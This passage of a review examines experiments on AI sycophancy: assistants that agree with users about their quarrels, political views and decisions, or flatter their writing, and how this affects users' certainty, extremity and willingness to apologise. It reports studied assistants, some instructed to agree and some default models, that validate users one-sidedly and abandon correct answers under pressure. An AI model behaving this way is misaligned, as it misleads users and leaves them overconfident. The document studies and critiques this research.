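The label had no detectable effect on how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not detectably change the effect of agreement on either. As in the 1997 flattery experiment, a real effect could have been missed, although this study was almost twenty times as large. The 95% interval for the effect of agreement on the sense of being right runs from 1.21 to 1.88 points. An interval for the difference between two such effects, one for each label, would be about 1.4 times as wide and extend nearly half a point in each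 direction. The AI label is therefore unlikely to cancel the influence of agreement, but a reduction of a fifth could easily have gone undetected.

The results give mixed support to the claim that people respond to computers as they do to people. Participants rated the same text differently depending on whether they thought it came from an AI or a human, and the trust they reported differed sharply between the two. But their verdicts on the quarrel moved by similar amounts in both cases.

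Nass and colleagues would have expected this split, since they held that people treat computers socially while denying it. But the result could also occur without a social response to a machine. The replies contained reasons, such as that the narrator had tried to keep the news quiet, and a reason can persuade a reader whoever wrote it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people a verdict without reasons. If labeling the verdict as human then made it more influential, the reasons had persuaded people in the original experiment. If the label still made no difference, the case for a social response would be stronger.

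The role-play may also have reduced the label's effect. Participants were answering for the narrator. Someone asked to imagine how the narrator would feel after being told "you are not in the wrong" may report that the narrator would feel vindicated, without considering who said it.

### Conflicts from people's own lives

The third experiment used real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, most of whom had never been in a situation "very similar" to any of four examples. The examples included going to an ex's art show without telling a partner and leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. The final sample of 800 people each described their own conflict and then discussed it with an assistant over eight turns.

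Both assistants ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathetic, but they took opposite views of the user's conduct. Neither was to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. Any difference in people's willingness to apologise therefore came mainly from the assistant's view of what had happened, not from direct advice.

The table shows the estimated effect of agreement in each experiment, in scale points. The figures for the tone experiment are for machine-like replies.

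| Response | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

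Every effect was smallest for real conflicts. The effect on the sense of being right was half as large as in the tone experiment, and the effect on willingness to repair was little more than a third as large. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, Cohen's d fell from about 1.3 to about 0.6 for the sense of being right, and from about 0.85 to about 0.26 for repair. A headline figure such as "28% less willing to apologise" therefore describes people imagining someone else's quarrel, while the reduction for people considering their own was 10%.

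The differences and percentages that Cheng and colleagues report are enough to estimate each group's average. In the live chats, the gap of 1.04 points was 25% of the average in the disapproving condition, so that average was about 4.2 and the average in the agreeing condition was about 5.2. The same calculation gives about 3.3 and 5.3 for the tone experiment, and about 3.6 and 5.1 for the label experiment.

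Participants who met with agreement gave nearly the same rating each time, a little over 5 out of 7. The effect of disapproval varied more. Participants readily accepted that a character from Reddit was in the wrong, but when an assistant criticised their own conduct, they stayed close to the middle of the scale. They knew more about the quarrel than the assistant did, and they had a stake in the answer. The conflicts also differed. The Reddit posts were ones that other users had condemned, while for the live chats the researchers sought cases in which either side could have a reasonable claim.

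Willingness to repair follows the opposite pattern. People who received disapproving responses averaged about 5 in all three experiments, while the average for those who received agreement rose from 3.7 in the tone experiment to 4.4 in the live chats. Someone who is told they did nothing wrong may still want to keep a friend, and that wish is presumably stronger when the friend is real rather than hypothetical. Some of the conflicts may also have ended long before the chat, perhaps with an apology. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the people, the conflicts and the length of the exchange all differed between experiments.

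The tone experiment suggested that a friendly manner might make disapproval as welcome as agreement. The live chats are evidence against this, because both assistants were instructed to be empathetic, yet people still trusted the agreeing one more and were more inclined to use it again. The preference was modest, around half a point, and may partly reflect how severe a view the other assistant took. Cheng and colleagues describe the wish to return as a sign of dependence, a word they also use in their title. But a rating, given after a single conversation, of whether one would use a tool again for similar questions is weak evidence of dependence, since people also want to reuse things they simply find useful.

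The effects on judgement did not depend much on who the participants were. Traits such as age and agreeableness were associated with how willing people were to make amends, but no trait reliably changed the effect of agreement. People with a favourable attitude to AI responded more strongly in the tone experiment, but not in the live chats. Those who considered the adviser objective also responded more strongly in the label experiment, although that impression was not randomly assigned. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their data at least give no sign that the average effect comes from a small, vulnerable group.

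### Approval compared with disapproval

None of these three experiments had a neutral condition, so their results can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. In the live chats, according to the procedure Cheng and colleagues describe, people also rated themselves only after the conversation. The experiment therefore did not measure a change in anyone's conviction, although Michigan Public reports that users of the agreeing assistant "became" 25% more convinced they were right.

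To compare their assistants with commercial ones, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations without special instructions. Both endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeing assistant did, so the agreeing condition resembles what people would have got from ChatGPT at the time. The comparison condition is unusual, because hardly anyone uses an assistant told to find them morally at fault. The live-chat result could equally be described as showing that a critical assistant makes people more willing to apologise than an ordinary one does.

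Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that advice from real people brings "social friction", which is unpleasant but teaches people how to get along. If disapproval influenced the participants, the experiments support Perry's view fairly directly, but they offer less support for the idea that approval distorts the judgment of people who would otherwise have judged themselves fairly.

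In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a single conversation with an agreeing assistant made people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. They found neither effect. They ran the experiment because users of an agreeing assistant in their three-week study had grown less satisfied with their social lives, and the researchers suspected that the assistant was turning people against their friends and relatives. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, also worked on the *Science* study.

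A model without special instructions already tends to side with the user, so Ibrahim and colleagues created the neutral assistant's replies in two steps. They first had GPT-4o write a reply with no instruction about which side to take. They then asked the model to remove any validating or affirming language.

If the researchers split the 1,099 people evenly between two assistants, they had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.17 standard deviations. The effects in the live chats were larger than that, even for willingness to repair, so a similar effect on blame should have shown up. This supports the view that much of the gap in the *Science* study came from the disapproving responses.

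One reason for caution is that the outcomes differ. People can feel more justified without thinking any worse of the other person, for example if they decide that a misunderstanding was nobody's fault. They may then see no need to apologise, and a question about blaming the other person would not detect the change. A direct test would ask users of a neutral assistant the questions from the live chats about being in the right and making amends.

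People may also have taken the neutral assistant's replies as tacit approval, as Cheng and colleagues found that readers often do. The blame experiment would then have compared open approval with tacit approval, so a small difference would not be surprising. Yet people do notice when the affirming language is gone. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the agreeing assistant felt considerably more validated than users of the neutral one (d = 0.73).

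The same doubt about the comparison applies to the finding that agreeing replies neglect the other person. In the live chats, fewer than one in ten of the agreeing assistant's messages invited the user to consider the other side's perspective, while the disapproving assistant's messages did this much more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus made people less willing to make amends. But an assistant told to argue that the user was wrong can hardly avoid mentioning the person who was wronged. In the blame experiment, where the alternative had no such instructions, agreement did not detectably reduce perspective-taking.

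It is also unclear which group judged its own conduct more accurately. The four Reddit disputes at least have a crowd's verdict, and by that standard the people who read the agreeing reply were too easy on themselves. The real conflicts have no such standard, because the researchers chose ambiguous ones and heard only one side of each. They also assigned the assistant's opinion at random, so some users of the disapproving assistant must have been largely blameless, and for them, being more willing to apologise was also a mistake. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy distorts judgement. The live chats support this only in the sense that both assistants changed what people thought of a quarrel by giving opinions unrelated to its facts.

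Studies by Ibrahim and colleagues found mixed evidence that an agreeing assistant makes users more certain than a neutral one does. Certainty is the outcome closest to feeling in the right. After one conversation, users rated the agreeing assistant higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). Over three weeks, users of the agreeing assistant felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one.

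## Experiments on opinions about politics and technology

In the experiments on quarrels, each agreeing reply took the user's side, praised them and gave reasons why they were right. Experiments on public questions have begun to separate these elements. For example, an assistant can compliment someone who distrusts driverless cars while describing the technology's benefits, or it can agree with them by listing only the dangers, without praising them.

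### Praise and agreement varied separately

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with one of four assistants, all running on GPT-4o. They chose the topic because opinion on it was evenly divided. In a pilot survey, 45% of people viewed driverless cars positively and 40% negatively, while opinion on climate change, social media and AI in healthcare leaned heavily one way.

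All four assistants had instructions to open with a neutral overview of driverless cars and ask for the user's opinion. The two agreeing versions then presented only benefits to supporters and only limitations and risks to sceptics. The two balanced versions kept presenting both sides whatever the user thought. One agreeing and one balanced version also praised the user warmly, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" The other two kept a professional style and avoided praise and emotion. All four drew on the same information, and the chats lasted just under six minutes on average.

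Afterwards, participants rated how *authentic* the assistant seemed by saying how much they agreed that its responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere and that it was pretending in order to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed the answers, so a high score on the 1-to-7 scale means the assistant seemed genuine.

| Manner | Agreeing | Balanced | Difference made by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
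| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Agreement lowered the praising assistant's score by 0.48 points and raised the plain one's by 0.38. These opposite effects nearly cancel when the two manners are averaged, so the agreeing assistants score 3.82 and the balanced ones 3.87. When the effect of one factor depends on another in this way, statisticians call it an *interaction*. Its size is the difference between the two effects, −0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86 points.

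Each of the four averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is roughly how much the average would vary if Sun and Wang repeated the experiment with new participants. This gives the interaction a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to −0.1, so there is probably some interaction, but it could be tiny or very large. Sun and Wang also call the half-point gap between the two praising assistants significant, but by their own figures it is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about 2. The gap between the two plain assistants is even smaller. The results are better evidence that praise changes how agreement comes across than that agreement harms a praising assistant or helps a plain one.

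Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tone experiment. Agreement made a machine-like adviser seem more trustworthy but had little effect on how trustworthy a friendly one seemed.

Sun and Wang suggest that people grow more suspicious as friendly signals increase, so they take agreement alone at face value but start to wonder about the motive when compliments come with it. Participants' written comments fit this explanation. Twenty-six people whose assistant both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose plain assistant agreed with him thought this was because he had been "making good points", not because of its programming.

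The explanation fits the plain, balanced assistant less well. It gave the fewest friendly signals, yet its authenticity score of 3.71 was barely higher than that of the assistant that both praised and agreed. Participants may have given low scores for two different reasons, because heavy praise seemed insincere or because a formal list of pros and cons seemed artificial. Separate averages for the three authenticity questions would show whether this happened.

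It is also unclear how much of the praise participants noticed. To check that the two manners differed, Sun and Wang asked them to rate how encouraging, warm and complimentary the assistant was. In a pilot with 98 people, the praising versions averaged 5.22 and the plain ones 4.52. In the main experiment, the averages were 4.97 and 4.81, a difference of only 0.16 points. Sun and Wang report this as significant, with an F statistic of 6.39, but the averages and their standard errors imply an F of about 1, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. If the averages are right, participants barely noticed the praise, and it is hard to see how it could have made them suspicious.

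The two factors also partly overlapped, because the instructions for the praising versions included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement. The praising, balanced assistant may therefore have told users they were right before presenting both sides. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the plain versions were more formal as well as less complimentary.

### How praise and agreement could affect trust

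Agreement may raise trust by reducing *psychological reactance*, the irritation and urge to resist that people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Users of the agreeing assistants reported less of it than users of the balanced ones (2.09 against 2.75). Praise may raise trust by increasing *social presence*, the sense of being in contact with somebody. The praising assistants averaged 4.10 on this measure and the plain ones 3.56. This suggests that participants noticed some difference in manner, though they may have noticed the formality more than the compliments.

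To estimate how much these feelings matter, Sun and Wang used *mediation analysis*, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate response. They estimate that agreement raised trust in the assistant's competence by 0.25 points by lowering reactance, and that praise raised it by 0.16 points by increasing social presence. But the effect of agreement on trust through authenticity was 0.16 points lower when the assistant also praised the user.

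Sun and Wang conclude that assistants that praise the user lose trust when they also adapt to the user's opinion. Their evidence for this concerns only the part of trust that depends on authenticity. An assistant that both praises and agrees gains trust in two ways and loses it in one. The estimates come from separate analyses and can't safely be added up. Still, such an assistant could seem less sincere and be trusted more than a plain, balanced one.

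Mediation analysis also has a general weakness. Sun and Wang randomly assigned people to assistants but could not randomly assign how sincere an assistant seemed. Someone who trusts an assistant for an unrelated reason may find it sincere because of that trust.

Participants rated driverless cars before and after the chat. On average their attitudes did not change, and most moved by no more than a point. But the average can't show whether people became more entrenched, because supporters who became more positive and sceptics who became more negative would cancel each other out. Sun and Wang therefore also counted the people whose opinion stayed the same or became stronger in its original direction. Among people who used an agreeing assistant, this was 73% with the plain version and 68% with the praising one. Among those who used a balanced assistant, it was 57% with the plain version and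 60% with the praising one.

Sun and Wang call this reinforcement, but the count includes people whose opinions did not change. The average change they report was slightly larger with the balanced assistants (0.45 points) than with the agreeing ones (0.34 and 0.40). Agreement may therefore have done more to preserve people's opinions than to strengthen them. With about 56 people per assistant, even the widest gap, between 73% and 57%, could be due to chance, and Sun and Wang present the analysis as exploratory.

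### Conversations about divisive political issues

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on divisive political subjects, with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views on gun control, and to question another group's views and introduce other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o as it normally behaves, and a fourth talked to it about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation.

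The second experiment used the same design, with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5 model, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers recruited similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so an overall shift toward more extreme opinions would not reflect only one party's supporters.

People who talked to an agreeing chatbot became more extreme and more certain, while people who talked to a disagreeing one became less so. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points with the agreeing chatbot and fell by 2.28 with the disagreeing one. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the agreeing chatbot. These changes are small, since an increase of 2.68 on a 100-point scale would move someone from 80 to just under 83.

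These figures are more informative than those from the quarrel experiments, which compared approval only with disapproval, because the conversation about pets provides a baseline. If both changes in extremity are relative to that baseline, people who talked to the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots ended up about five points apart, and agreement accounts for slightly more than half of the difference.

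However, people can sometimes talk themselves into a stronger view just by going over it, and talking about pets doesn't make them think about gun control. Iyer reports that the group that discussed gun control with an uninstructed GPT-4o did not become significantly more extreme in their views, although the researchers had predicted they would. Discussing the subject therefore doesn't seem to explain the agreeing chatbot's effect, though it could account for a small part of it.

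The same result suggests that a default assistant does not necessarily entrench political opinions. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that the same model, without instructions, endorsed users' conduct in a quarrel about as often as an assistant told to endorse it. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had plenty of material on both sides of the gun debate, but only the user's account of a quarrel. The political result covers one model and one issue, so other default assistants may behave differently.

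Participants liked the agreeing chatbots more than the disagreeing ones and chose to use them more often. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds which side to take. Presumably someone who believes that gun control saves lives considers arguments for gun control accurate rather than slanted.

This seems to conflict with the complaints about a "yes man" in the driverless-car experiment, but a user could find an assistant fawning and still accept its account of the evidence as fair. To find out whether users do, researchers would have to ask the same people whether the assistant was trying to please them and whether its information was slanted.

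In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of political chatbots, most participants correctly reported whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, but they recognised disagreement less reliably than agreement. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone made its disagreement less obvious. If so, the way a chatbot disagrees may be part of why people judge it as biased.

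Disagreement can have a larger effect than agreement when researchers measure opinion change in either direction instead of how extreme opinions become. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compares three kinds of chatbot that people talked to before discussing an issue with another person. The chatbot that opposed people's views shifted their opinions more than the other two. This is partly because someone who already strongly agrees with a statement can't move any further in that direction but can move a long way in the other.

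After talking to a chatbot that agreed with their political views, participants were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Players praised in the 1997 guessing game also rated their own performance more highly, but the computer had praised that performance. Participants can hardly have learned from a short conversation about gun control or healthcare that they were more empathetic than they thought. They may have rated themselves more highly because they were in a good mood, which could wear off quickly.

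### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually tells users that their political view is reasonable and supplies evidence for it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the agreeing chatbots offered facts that supported the user's position, while others validated it without facts. The researchers divided the disagreeing chatbots in the same way.

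When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to one that agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to one that disagreed. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that selective facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation.

On this account, removing the compliments from an agreeable assistant would make it less enjoyable but no less likely to entrench opinions. Checking its facts would not solve the problem either, because a supporter of gun control could find that everything the assistant said was correct and still have heard only the evidence for their own side.

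Selective facts may also help explain the results of the experiments on quarrels, where an AI label lowered trust in a reply but did not detectably weaken its influence. The agreeing replies in those experiments also gave reasons that favoured one side.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that one-sided facts have an effect than that validation has none. Finding a difference within one pair of chatbots but not the other doesn't show that the two pairs differ from each other. That requires a separate statistical test. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four chatbots and a control group, each group had fewer than 240 people. With groups that small, they would often miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, so validation could have made people slightly more extreme without the researchers detecting it.

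The facts comparison was also between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, so some of the difference may have come from people who became more moderate after hearing facts against their position.

Sun and Wang's agreeing assistants selected facts in the same one-sided way, but users did not clearly become more extreme. The two results are compatible because a change of 2.68 percentage points would be only about 0.16 points on Sun and Wang's seven-point scale, and they had far too few participants to detect a change that small.

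### An assistant that puts accuracy first

Participants in the political experiments preferred an agreeing chatbot to one instructed to challenge them, but this doesn't show that they would prefer it to an ordinary assistant. The opinion study by Naveed and Fain allows that comparison, because its 200 participants talked to a default assistant, a mildly or strongly sycophantic version, or an objective version that put accuracy before agreement. All four versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

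Each participant discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. The table shows how much lower the objective version scored than the others for respect and satisfaction on five-point scales, after Naveed and Fain adjusted for differences between participants.

| Rating | Behind the default | Behind the mildly sycophantic version | Behind the strongly sycophantic version |
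|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective version's information and reasoning about half a point less than the default assistant's.

The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher than the default on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction. These differences are uncertain by about a quarter of a point in either direction, so extra sycophancy is unlikely to have a large advantage. People seem to have preferred the default assistant's agreeableness to none, but they did not value more of it.

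The low ratings for the objective version may have little to do with accuracy. It was instructed to correct users directly, point out flaws in their reasoning without being asked, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. It was also told to be respectful, whereas the sycophantic versions were told to be warm and supportive. The versions therefore differed in agreement, praise, bluntness and probably length. Of the four combinations of tone and agreement in Sun and Wang's design, Naveed and Fain in effect tested only two, a plain assistant that did not simply agree and a praising one that did, so they could not separate the effects of tone and agreement.

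A warm assistant that keeps its own judgement might avoid the low ratings. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the assistant that praised users but remained balanced received close to the highest authenticity score. Thirteen participants said they appreciated being challenged by an assistant that also acknowledged their opinion. One liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

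Naveed and Fain call their main finding an "accuracy-approval gap". They measured accuracy separately, without human participants. Each version answered factual questions and then faced a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. On a general-knowledge test without such pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the objective version's advantage came from keeping its correct answers under pressure rather than from greater knowledge.

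Participants had little chance to see this advantage, because the question of whether to ban single-use plastics has no correct answer. Naveed and Fain point out that the low ratings do not mean that people knowingly prefer false information. Still, a developer who chose between these versions on user ratings alone would reject the one that gave way least under pressure.

Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions. People moved away from the neutral point in 28% of discussions with the mildly sycophantic version, 26% with the strongly sycophantic version, 28% with the default assistant and 19% with the objective version. The default assistant therefore behaved much like the sycophantic versions. Rathje and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o, but the studies used different models, topics and measures of extremity.

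With around 150 discussions per version, Naveed and Fain would probably have missed an effect like the one Iyer reports. Each step on their five-point scale covers a quarter of its range, so an average increase of 2.68 percentage points would require one additional step in only about one discussion in nine.

Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between the versions. The objective version stood out only because confidence fell more often, in 14% of its discussions, compared with 4% for the default, 7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 10% for the strongly sycophantic one. If agreement protects people from doubt, the strongly sycophantic version should have had the lowest figure, but it had the second highest. However, these percentages represent only about 20 discussions for the objective version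 and five for the default, so the ranking is unreliable. After Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, the overall difference between the four versions was just short of statistical significance.

### Feedback on people's own writing

Flattery could harm people's writing more than their opinions, because a writer who hears only compliments doesn't learn what to fix. In tests without human participants, Naveed and Fain had each version of the assistant assess poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a statement from the user. When the user claimed to "really like" a piece, the default assistant's feedback became more positive in 95% of the cases where it differed. The figure for the objective version was 65%, so even an assistant instructed to be accurate was often more generous to work the user liked.

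Naveed and Fain then had 198 other people write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, received at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, and revised the draft themselves. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback.

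The emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in quality between the groups' final drafts. Users of the objective version added about 15 words per email, while the other groups added seven to nine.

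Naveed and Fain note that the emails may have been too simple to reveal a difference. Their instructions also limited how sycophantic the feedback could be. In every condition, they told the assistant to help participants improve their drafts, which included identifying problems with clarity, grammar and tone. The strongly sycophantic version was therefore told never to correct users directly but also encouraged to find faults in their emails. Its users probably received more criticism than they would have from an assistant that was free to flatter them. Sycophancy might do more harm when a writer asks whether a piece is any good, because undeserved praise could persuade them not to revise it.

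## Experiments with correct answers and paid decisions

An opinion on gun control can't be scored as right or wrong, and participants lose nothing by reporting a more extreme one. Other experiments have used questions with correct answers, or decisions that affected participants' pay. These experiments can show whether an agreeable assistant changes what people do, and sometimes whether it makes them less accurate.

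### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

The largest of these experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), gave 1,510 adults in the United States ten decision tasks each, drawn at random from a set of thirty. The researchers took the tasks from an existing economics study so that they could not pick ones likely to show an effect. Seven tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a taxpayer's bill from a simplified schedule. The rest depended at least partly on what people wanted, valued or expected, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The answer could affect the participant's pay in 24 of the 30 tasks.

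Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, they decided without any conversation. In another third, they first talked to a default-style assistant, which had instructions to be friendly and brief. In the remaining tasks, the assistant had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Everyone experienced all three conditions, in random order. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the roughly 10,000 conversations lasted about three minutes each. Each conversation began with a prepared message describing which way the user leaned, which most people sent unedited.

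To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or the other, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the assistant raised. On average, 62% of the considerations raised by the default-style assistant supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Two of the conversations were about a shared fund. Three players each had $3 and could pay any part of it in. The fund then grew by a fifth and was split equally, so each dollar returned only 40 cents to the player who paid it in, although the group gained. One participant, who was leaning towards paying little, discussed this arithmetic with the default-style assistant. The assistant suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant paid in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic assistant that people tend not to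 share. That assistant called this past experience "a valuable guide", and the participant paid nothing. Two examples can't establish an effect, but they show the kind of difference that the averages measure.

### Whether choices moved apart

If an assistant entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call the distance between the two groups' average choices *divergence*. Suppose that, without a conversation, people who lean towards generosity send the stranger $1.80 on average and people who lean the other way send $0.80, a gap of $1.00. If a conversation changes the averages to $1.90 and $0.70, the gap grows to $1.20 and choices have diverged. If it changes them to $1.70 and $0.90, the gap shrinks to $0.80 and choices have converged. If both groups send 20 cents more, the gap stays the same, even though the assistant has influenced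 both.

To combine dollars, percentages and yes-or-no choices, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of choices in that task. Without a conversation, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The default-style assistant reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval roughly 0.15 to 0.29). It drew both groups towards the middle by similar amounts, even though it mostly argued for the user's leaning.

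The more sycophantic assistant reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The interval runs from a reduction of about 0.10 to an increase of about 0.04, so a large average divergence is unlikely. However, the two assistants' effects clearly differed, so sycophancy did affect participants. The extra one-sidedness cancelled most of the convergence that an ordinary conversation produced.

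The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the convergence, because three of the tasks offered only two options. In those tasks, a conversation that weakens a person's leaning can reverse their choice, but one that strengthens it leaves the choice the same. When the researchers replaced these three choices with ratings of how certain people were, the reduction in the gap fell to 0.14, which is about a third smaller but still well above zero.

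The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It grew noticeably only when people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be due to chance. The researchers worded the leaning buttons wrongly in the task about payment for giving up a carbon offset, but leaving that task out hardly changes the overall result.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks and the assistant to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the results. About 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. If it was, 82% expected choices to move further apart, and only 10% expected them to converge as much as they did. The survey drew the experts' attention to sycophancy just before asking about its effects, which may have encouraged them to predict harm. Even so, their answers suggest that the tasks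 did not look obviously safe beforehand.

Most of the experts who did predict convergence thought that obvious sycophancy would backfire and make people reconsider. If that were true, the more sycophantic assistant should have brought the groups closer together than the default-style one did, but it did the opposite.

### Why an ordinary conversation brought people closer

Conlon and Schwardmann think the main reason is that the assistant gave people useful information, though selectively. Choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They converged less when a larger share of its points supported the user. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about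 politics, where selective facts seemed to matter more than validation.

These patterns are only correlations, because the researchers did not control what came up in each conversation. A user who was already wavering may have asked questions that drew out more opposing arguments. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology plan to vary two kinds of sycophancy independently, according to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*. In "numerical" sycophancy, a model shifts its answer towards the user's belief, while "verbal" sycophancy consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. The project has not yet produced results.

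A conversation also gives people more time to think than an immediate decision does. The researchers found no link between the length of a conversation and convergence, but this is a weak test because every conversation had to last between two and a half and four minutes. Adding a group that spent three minutes thinking alone would show whether the extra time matters.

People who used AI at least weekly converged more after talking to the default-style assistant (0.26 standard deviations) than people who used it less often (0.10). The researchers suggest that regular users have learned to adjust for an assistant's bias, an idea they set out in a formal model. But regular users also found the conversations more useful, and may have been better at getting information out of them.

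### Accuracy and confidence

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so someone who gave less after a conversation did not obviously make a better choice. In an earlier discussion paper, Conlon and Schwardmann called the effect "depolarization", but the term refers to the distance between choices in tasks like these, not to political hostility. Only the seven tasks with correct answers can show whether advice improved people's judgement.

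The table gives the main effects of each assistant compared with no conversation, in standard deviations. The second row shows the difference between the groups in how confident people were about which side of the scale the right answer was on. A positive number in that row means that people became surer of the side they already leaned toward.

| Outcome | Default-style assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
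|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the groups' confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, where there was a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty, where there was a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty in the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The default-style assistant made people slightly more accurate and slightly more certain. The more sycophantic one increased certainty by at least as much, but may not have improved accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its reduction in errors fell to 0.04, which could be due to chance. People's accuracy did not differ clearly between the two assistants, so the results don't establish that the extra sycophancy made people worse at the tasks. It may have made them more confident than their answers justified.

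The second row also qualifies the finding that extra sycophancy did not push people apart, because their confidence diverged even though their choices did not. Someone can send the stranger the same 80 cents and feel surer that it was the right amount. This fits the political experiments, in which people became more certain after conversations in which the AI agreed with them, and the quarrel experiments, which mainly measured how far people felt they were in the right. A study that measures only choices can miss such a change, which might matter later if a confident person stops looking for advice.

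### Other assistants and what users prefer

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether commercial assistants were much more sycophantic than the default-style assistant, which would make it a poor guide to everyday use. They sent the experiment's prepared opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models available in September 2026. Every model, on average, raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the default-style assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. The researchers found no upward or downward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

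This comparison covers only each model's first reply. A model can start out balanced and give in to the user later, as the default assistant often did when Naveed and Fain had a simulated user argue for wrong answers. The rating model also found no considerations on either side in about a quarter of replies, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which pulls all the models' scores towards 50% and makes differences between them harder to see. The comparison is good evidence that the experiment did not use an unusually balanced assistant, but weaker evidence about how commercial assistants behave in long conversations.

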